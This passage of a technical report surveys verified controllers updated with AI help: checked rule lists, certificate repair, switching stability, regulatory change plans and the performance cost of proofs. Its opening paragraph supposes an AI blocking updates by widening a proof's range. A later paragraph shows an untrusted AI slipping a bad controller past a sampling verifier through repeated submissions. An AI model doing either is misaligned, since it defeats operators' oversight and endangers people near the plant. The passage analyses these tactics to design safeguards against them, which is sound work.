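The first view seems right about harms that the specification rules out, as long as the AI can't change the model. If the model has to change often, operators could let the AI widen the range of behavior that the proof covers but require human approval to narrow it. An AI could still block updates by widening the range until no new proof can be found, but it couldn't make an existing proof cover less of the real world.

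### Keep, reuse or generate

An experiment on simple simulated tasks shows how rarely the AI may need to return. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) built an adaptation manager that picks a controller before each run. In their main test, a robot visits three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on the way to each with probability at least 0.7.

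The controller is a list of rules, such as "take any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal and can't slip onto the obstacle's path". The language model writes only these rules. People wrote the requirements, the form of the world model and the vocabulary for the rules.

When the robot gets a new map, the manager checks the current rule list with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome. If the list meets every requirement, the manager keeps it. Otherwise, the manager checks the other lists in its library and switches to the one that passes by the widest margin. If none passes, the manager prompts the language model for a new list, and PRISM reports where and why each attempt fails. The manager uses the new list and adds it to the library only if it passes on the new map. If generation fails, the manager postpones the run.

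In one example, the current list would reach the goals in the right order with probability 0.793, below the required 0.8. The manager rejected it, and the language model wrote a list that raised the probability to 0.822.

Rule lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 for grids of at most 11 × 11 passed on 91% of random test grids as large as 20 × 20 and on 89% of grids with patterned layouts. The best learned controllers passed on 77% and 60%, respectively. Feedback from the checker helped on the random grids. Without it, the model's first attempt passed on 76%, and repeated fresh starts raised that only to 77%. The method failed completely on long games of Pac-Man, where the requirement left almost no room for error.

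Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808 seconds. Calculating a strategy for one map was quicker than generating a list, but the strategy worked only on that map. Including generation time, reusing a list took less total time than calculating separate strategies after about nine 10 × 10 maps or three 14 × 14 maps.

The researchers ran the three main test sequences, which had 36 runs in total, with each of three starting libraries, making 108 runs. In 95 of these, a stored list passed, so the manager didn't call the language model. It called the model in the other 13 and got a usable list in nine of them. The model never chose a move while the robot was running.

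Keeping the AI out of the control loop is easier here because the robot can wait between runs, while an aircraft can't wait 13 minutes for a controller. Arya and colleagues also assume that the model of each map is exact, including the chance of slipping, so their guarantee doesn't cover a floor more slippery than modeled.

### Changing only part of a controller

An update may need only a small repair. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that responds to a new obstacle after deployment by changing the controller and its barrier certificate only in a box around the obstacle. The program first tries to repair the certificate alone. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. The repair succeeded for all five new obstacles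 tested and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything failed in most cases, and where it worked, the local repair was 17.3 times faster.

Some updates don't need an AI. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote a program that plays Flappy Bird. The researchers then changed the game's physics in eight ways, such as altering gravity. If the program failed under the new physics, they refitted its numerical constants automatically, without calling the language model again. These controllers had no proofs, but people could verify a program for a whole range of constants and let ordinary software choose among them.

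Not every new plant needs a new proof, either. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a verified controller and its certificate carry over to a larger network with the same local structure, without being retrained or verified again.

### When each controller is safe but the switch isn't

Suppose the toy plant's operators replace the usual controller with a gentler one that never pushes harder than 0.6, to spare the actuator. The new controller's envelope ends at 3. If the plant is at x = 4 when the new controller takes over, x rises to 4.2, then 4.44, and keeps growing. Both controllers have correct proofs, but the new one's proof doesn't cover starting at x = 4.

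Repeated switching can be dangerous even when both envelopes cover every state, as with the earlier plant that had two operating modes. Suppose a different plant also has two variables. Under the first controller, each second

x becomes 0.5x + 2y, and y becomes 0.5y

Under the second,

x becomes 0.5x, and y becomes 2x + 0.5y

As matrices, these are [0.5 2; 0 0.5] and [0.5 0; 2 0.5]. Either controller alone brings the plant to zero from any starting state. From x = 0 and y = 1, the first takes x to 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and so on down to zero, while y halves every second.

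Alternating the controllers every second from the same start takes the plant to (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), then (9, 2.13), then (4.5, 19.1). The deviation soon grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two seconds.

Switching goes wrong here because each proof covers only the fall in one certificate while its controller runs, not the jump in value when the certificate changes. The first controller always lowers V₁ = x² + 10y², and the second always lowers V₂ = 10x² + y². In the first second, V₁ falls from 10 to 6.5, but V₂ is 40.25 at the new state. The second controller then lowers V₂ to 28.1, by which point V₁ is 181.6.

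One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which each controller must stay in service. Here V falls by at least 17% a second, and a switch can multiply it by at most 10, so a dwell time of twelve seconds is enough to cancel the jump. A direct calculation shows that five seconds is enough. The deviation can still double in the meantime, so a safety limit needs a separate check. A dwell time also delays the replacement of a controller that is performing badly.

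The other remedy is a shared certificate, whose value must fall under every controller allowed into service. If it always falls at some minimum rate or faster, the plant settles however often the controllers change. The absolute value of x works for all the toy rules with k between 0.3 and 2.1, because each of them shrinks small deviations by at least 10% a second. The two controllers above have no shared certificate, so a verifier that required one would reject at least one of them. Requiring every replacement to pass with the existing certificate makes frequent updates much safer, but it also rules out good controllers that need a different one.

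Lv and colleagues use a condition of this kind at the border of the repaired box, which a vehicle may cross many times. Suppose the barrier certificate's value after each step must be at most half its value before. If the old certificate lies between -2 and -1 just before the vehicle enters the box, the new one must be at most -1 just after. The same test applies when the vehicle leaves.

Few systems with a language model have been analyzed this way. Du and Chan write that stability across switches triggered by the model remains "largely unanalyzed".

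### How small risks add up

Suppose each update involves writing a new specification, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. With daily updates, the chance of at least one wrong specification in a year is

1 - 0.999^365 = 31%

With hourly updates, the yearly chance of at least one error is over 99.9%. To keep that chance at 5%, the error rate must be about 1 in 7,000 for daily updates and 1 in 170,000 for hourly ones. NL2RCtrl, which abstains when it can't keep misreadings within a set limit, stopped issuing controllers when that limit was 10%.

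The errors may not be independent. An AI that misreads an instruction the same way every day makes a single mistake that is less likely to occur in a given year but lasts longer. The expected time under a wrong specification is about nine hours a year with either hourly or daily updates. Hourly updates are no worse than daily ones for harms that build up slowly, such as wasted fuel, but a single hour under a wrong specification may be enough to cause a crash.

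Keeping the specification fixed removes most of this risk, because people then only have to get it right once. The same calculation applies to the world model if each update revises it.

Repeated submissions also weaken a verifier that relies on sampling. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad controllers, an AI that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A full proof doesn't have this weakness, which is another reason to prefer one when the AI is untrusted.

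Medical researchers have studied a related problem called bio-creep, in which a series of approved changes gradually makes a product worse. Suppose a program detects 87% of blocked arteries, and the regulator accepts any update that improves one measure and loses at most one percentage point on another. Ten updates could lower detection to 77% without breaking the rule. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) found in simulations that simple approval rules often allowed such a decline. Rules that limited the total error over all the tests controlled the decline and still approved most of the good updates.

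However, those simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error limits hold only under that assumption, and drift is a common reason for updating a controller. Verified controllers can avoid one form of creep if each has to meet a fixed requirement instead of nearly matching the last one. If each new envelope were allowed to be 1% smaller than the last, 100 updates could leave only 37% of the original.

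### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law already lets manufacturers get future changes approved before they make them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to do this for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Later changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission.

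The December 2024 text of the FDA's guidance asks for a plan made up of three documents. The first lists the specific changes planned, the second describes how the manufacturer will develop and test them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, manufacturers have to assess the risks individually and cumulatively. The plan can allow software to install updates automatically. If a manufacturer doesn't follow the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

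One rule also limits how far changes can accumulate from one device to the next. Some manufacturers win clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new one with the version from before those changes.

A similar plan for the toy controller could let an AI choose any k between 0.3 and 2.1, if the verifier accepts the new controller with the existing certificate. Otherwise, the current controller stays in place. Changes to the specification, the verifier or the assumed strength of the actuator would need a new application.

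Aviation's approval system suits slower replacement. Each approval applies to a particular version of the software, and a company that changes the software has to work out what the change affects and verify those parts again. Even with a qualified code generator, people have to review the new design. Regulators could presumably approve a range of settings in advance, since engineers can verify the whole range as part of the original software. A new neural network every day would be much harder to fit into this process.

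Both systems depend on people foreseeing what will need to change. Operators may need the AI's help most when a plant drifts in a way nobody expected, but the replacement controller the AI proposes will probably fall outside any plan that regulators approved.

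## How much performance does a verified controller give up?

There is no general published figure for how much performance a verified controller gives up, because researchers rarely build the best certified controller and the best uncertified one for the same plant and compare them. The closest comparisons suggest that the loss can be nearly zero when engineers include the safety requirement in training. It is larger when the proof has to assume much worse conditions than the plant usually encounters.

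### Where the losses come from

Some of what looks like lost performance is a physical limit. No controller can save the toy plant beyond x = 5, so a proof that covers only states up to that point gives nothing up. From x = 4, no controller can bring the plant to zero in less than nine seconds, because it has to push at full strength for the first eight. The rule u = -0.7x needs eleven seconds to get within 0.1 of zero. A verifier would also accept u = -1.2x, cut off at the actuator's limits, which takes nine. Engineers might still choose the slower rule because it tolerates delayed measurements, but that choice would add the two seconds even without a proof.

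Verification does reduce performance when the proof has to cover conditions that rarely occur. If x might grow by as much as 30% a second, the certified range ends at 3.33 instead of 5. Suppose the plant's output is proportional to x, so the operators want to keep x as high as they safely can. Whenever the growth rate is actually 20%, the narrower range reduces output by a third.

Cautious actions can reduce speed in the same way. Suppose the car with the braking guard can see only 50 m ahead and must be able to stop within that distance. If the guard assumes dry-road braking of 5 m/s², the car may drive at 20 m/s. If it assumes wet-road braking of 3 m/s², the limit is about 16 m/s. The lower limit delays the car on a dry day with no benefit, but a car driving at the higher limit on a wet day could hit an obstacle. A guard that measured the road's grip could switch between the two limits,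 though its proof would then depend on that measurement.

Engineers may also have to choose a different kind of controller to suit the verifier. Chaudhury and colleagues trained a simple linear rule and a neural network to steer a wheeled vehicle past two obstacles. The linear rule avoided the obstacles in every sampled run, but the fast verifier's loose bounds overlapped one of them, so it could confirm that the network was safe but not the linear rule. Engineers with only the linear rule would have had to discard it or use a slower verifier.

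Finally, modelling and proof take time. Suppose a new controller would cut energy use by 8% for two years. If verification keeps it out of service for the first three months, the average saving over the two years is 7%.

### Comparisons on the same plant

Chaudhury and colleagues also come closest to a test with and without verification. They trained two controllers with different penalties for loose bounds, weighted 4 for one and 0.05 for the other, and the two drove almost identically. Making the controller easy to verify therefore gave up almost no performance here. However, the test was small, and the researchers compared the vehicle's paths rather than a score.

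Restricting engineers to a readable formula may also sacrifice less performance than many studies suggest. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained network with a geometric controller, a formula derived from the physics of a drone. The drone carried an arm whose tip had to follow a moving target. The network had three layers of 256 units, and the formula had eight adjustable gains.

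Earlier comparisons had often given the network three advantages. Researchers trained the network on the exact score used in the test but tuned the formula by hand. They trained the network on the kind of flight being tested but tuned the formula on something easier, such as hovering. They also often told only the network where the target would go next. When Kunapuli and colleagues removed these advantages, the two controllers performed about equally well. The formula had a smaller error once the drone had settled, and the network recovered faster from a bad start, so the network did better on agile flights and the formula on slow ones.

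Neither controller had a certificate, but a formula with eight gains is much easier to analyze than a network of that size. So for slow tasks, engineers who want a proof could probably use the formula and lose little performance.

### Training with the filter in place

If a verified filter guards a learned controller, the cost depends heavily on whether engineers add the filter before or after training.

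In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested this on a small drone that had to follow a path without crossing set limits. A network trained without the filter followed the path poorly once the filter was added. Such a controller can keep outputting actions that the filter blocks, which makes the plant jerk back and forth. The researchers then filtered every action during training, subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of each correction, and started each run from a state where the filter could find a safe way to continue. These changes prevented violations during training, and the network learned from fewer trials and flew better with the filter on.

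*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter does not reduce long-run performance. Such a filter changes an action only if it could take the plant out of the largest set of states in which the plant can stay safe forever. The learner can still choose every safe action, and the filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe one, so the best policy behind the filter performs exactly as well as the best safe policy. Any learning algorithm that would find the best policy for an ordinary task will also find it with the filter in place.

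A filter less permissive than this gives up some performance. The toy plant can stay safe anywhere up to x = 5, but the shield described earlier stops it at 4.9. If output is proportional to x, that shield reduces output by 2%. The theorem also compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies, so a policy that sometimes crashes could still perform better.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car with more than 40 measurements. One was a predictive filter whose escape maneuver was to stop the car. The other used a network's estimate of which states were safe. The researchers compared both filters with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a violation ended the run, and with a method that limits the average amount of violation. They trained each version five times.

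With the stopping filter, the car never broke a safety rule, even during training. With the estimating filter it broke some, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. The filtered cars scored as well as the car with ordinary reinforcement learning at driving to a goal. When the cars had to drive fast around a circle close to a wall, the one with the stopping filter learned substantially faster than the others and finished with the highest score. The researchers think this is probably because fast driving near the wall leads an unfiltered learner to hit it, while the filtered learner spends its trials driving safely. The stopping filter needs an accurate simulation of the car, which was easy to provide because the whole test ran in simulation.

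Using a certified controller also gives up no performance when the rules forbid uncertified ones. Suppose an uncertified controller would save a power plant 10% of its fuel and a certified one would save 6%. If the regulator forbids the uncertified one, the plant can choose only between the certified controller and its old one, which saves nothing.

### Drone racing

Drone racing is a demanding test because a drone near its limits has little spare thrust to correct errors. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned network with two methods of optimal control, which use a mathematical model of the drone to calculate its commands. In trajectory tracking, a program spends hours computing the fastest path before the flight, and the drone then follows it. In contouring control, the drone repeatedly replans in flight, balancing speed against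 staying close to a simpler path. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, used to design all three | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | No successful flights | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No successful flights | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

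Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps in simulation, where it used the simulator's own model, but it crashed immediately on the real drone. In earlier work, researchers had made it reliable by planning the path with less thrust than the drone could deliver. It then finished every flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, 14% slower than the learned network, which failed in 15% of its real flights. This gives some idea of how much a safety margin slows a racing drone, although neither controller had a proof.

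Song and colleagues conclude that learning beat optimal control because it could pursue the real goal directly, without following a planned path. When they trained a network to follow the same planned path as the optimal controller, it did so less accurately. A network rewarded for progress through the gates coped with the realistic simulator, where the path-following network failed. A verifier doesn't need a planned path, so the result doesn't show that a certificate would have slowed the network down. Engineers could reward a network for progress in the same way and then try to certify it.

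Learned racing controllers have since improved. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, using one camera and motion sensors. The drone's network has three layers of 64 units and sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. Researchers already use networks of that size in verification benchmarks, so the harder part of a proof would be modeling the camera and the aerodynamics.

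The team also gave up speed for reliability, though it didn't prove anything about its networks. Its fastest network completed the course in 16.56 seconds. Its most reliable one took over 23 seconds and finished 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), with most of the failures due to development or hardware problems. In simulation, all the networks succeeded about 90% of the time when the drone's properties varied by up to 30%, so the team couldn't tell from these tests which would be most reliable in the hall.

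During the fastest lap, the forces on the drone sometimes went outside that 30% range, but it kept flying. If its controller had been certified for that range and a backup controller had taken over outside it, the team might have lost the lap even though nothing had gone wrong.

Model-based methods have also improved. In *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC*, Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues (2025) start with an existing controller's flight and improve it lap by lap. On a real drone, this method cut the lap time of an aggressively tuned model-based controller by 6.05%. That is more than the 3% gap between contouring control and the learned network in Song and colleagues' real flights, but the studies used different setups, so it is unclear which approach is now faster.

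Preparing a policy in advance can improve performance. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) tested a drone planner that predicts a rival's reactions. This planner beat a simpler one at moderate speeds but lost its advantage at high speeds because it took too long to compute. A network trained offline for the same task was about 14 times faster and beat both planners, in simulation and on real drones. The network had no certificate, but a verified controller would have the same advantage over an AI that has to compute each action before taking it.

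### Cooling buildings

Where a mistake does little harm, operators may accept a learned controller without a proof. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a building-management company. The controller chooses settings for the cooling equipment and switches parts of it on and off. It screens out some of the possible actions, then normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. It saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the sites as a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building.

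These tests built on Google's better-known work on cooling its own data centers. The survey doesn't count that work as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no known public primary source shows that a learned policy chose the actions. Google may have used predictive control, in which software forecasts the effects of possible actions and picks the best. The survey also notes that the evidence from commercial buildings comes from two experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

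It isn't clear that learned control saves more energy than the best model-based control. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports that a learned controller cut energy costs by 8% at a plant that cools several buildings. That is about as much as other studies report for predictive control, though the learned controller needed much less computation during operation.

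Nobody seems to have published a certified version of any of these cooling controllers, so the amount of performance lost by adding a proof is unknown. The loss may well be small if most of the savings come from settings far from the safety limits.

### ARIA's target

ARIA's programme set an ambitious performance target for the part that was meant to train verifiable policies. Dalrymple's thesis called for a learned controller for "a complex system of significance", with a provable bound on its probability of unsafe behavior. In simulation, the controller had to outperform uncertified ones and cope better with adverse events. Dalrymple wanted to disprove the claim that AI systems with such guarantees can't compete economically.

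Nobody appears to have met this target. Oh and colleagues' filtered car beat ordinary reinforcement learning on one task, and Arya and colleagues' checked rule lists passed on more maps than learned controllers did. Both results come from small test problems. The steel-mill controllers are closer to industry, but their proofs cover only what the controller requests. ACAS X outperformed TCAS in simulation, but it has no certificate for the finished policy.

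ARIA cancelled this part of the programme in November 2025, and Ammann doesn't restate the target in the current thesis. She still wants certificates for physical systems to cover performance as well as safety, and to let users compare the results with existing systems. But the programme is due to end in 2027 and is concentrating on cybersecurity, so ARIA may never test Dalrymple's original claim.

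### Is 5% of the value enough?

The original thesis also assumed that guaranteed systems could be worth choosing even if they provided far less value than unrestricted AI. It describes two players who each decide whether to race ahead with unrestricted AI or use powerful AI only with guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. Its goal was to show that this period could last less than 15 years and that guaranteed systems could meanwhile provide more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value. It argues that, under plausible assumptions, each player would then do best to hold back as long as the other does too. If the period is too long or the value too low, each player would do better to race regardless of what the other does.

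The threshold can be so low because most of the value comes later. The thesis discounts future income at 5.33% a year. At that rate, about 46% of the present value of a steady income comes after the first 15 years. A player that earns 5% of the full income for 15 years and all of it afterwards therefore keeps

46% + 5% × 54% ≈ 49%

of the total. Earning nothing during those 15 years would still leave 46%. In one of the thesis's own examples, the period lasts 10 years, guaranteed systems earn 16.9% of the full income, and the player keeps about 66%. The length of the period therefore matters much more than how well the guaranteed systems perform during it. The result also depends on how likely unrestricted AI is to cause a catastrophic accident. If the risk is low enough, racing is best for each player, and if it is high enough, neither wants to race.

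By this standard, a lap that takes 14% longer hardly matters. Tasks that nobody can verify are a bigger problem. If certified systems could do a tenth of unrestricted AI's valuable work, and did it 80% as well, they would provide 8% of the value. At the same quality, a twentieth of the work would provide only 4%, which is below the threshold.

A company choosing a controller can accept less performance loss, because its customers can go to a competitor. A delivery firm whose certified drones are 14% slower may lose business to a rival with uncertified ones, unless the law requires certificates or the rival's drones crash often enough to put customers off.
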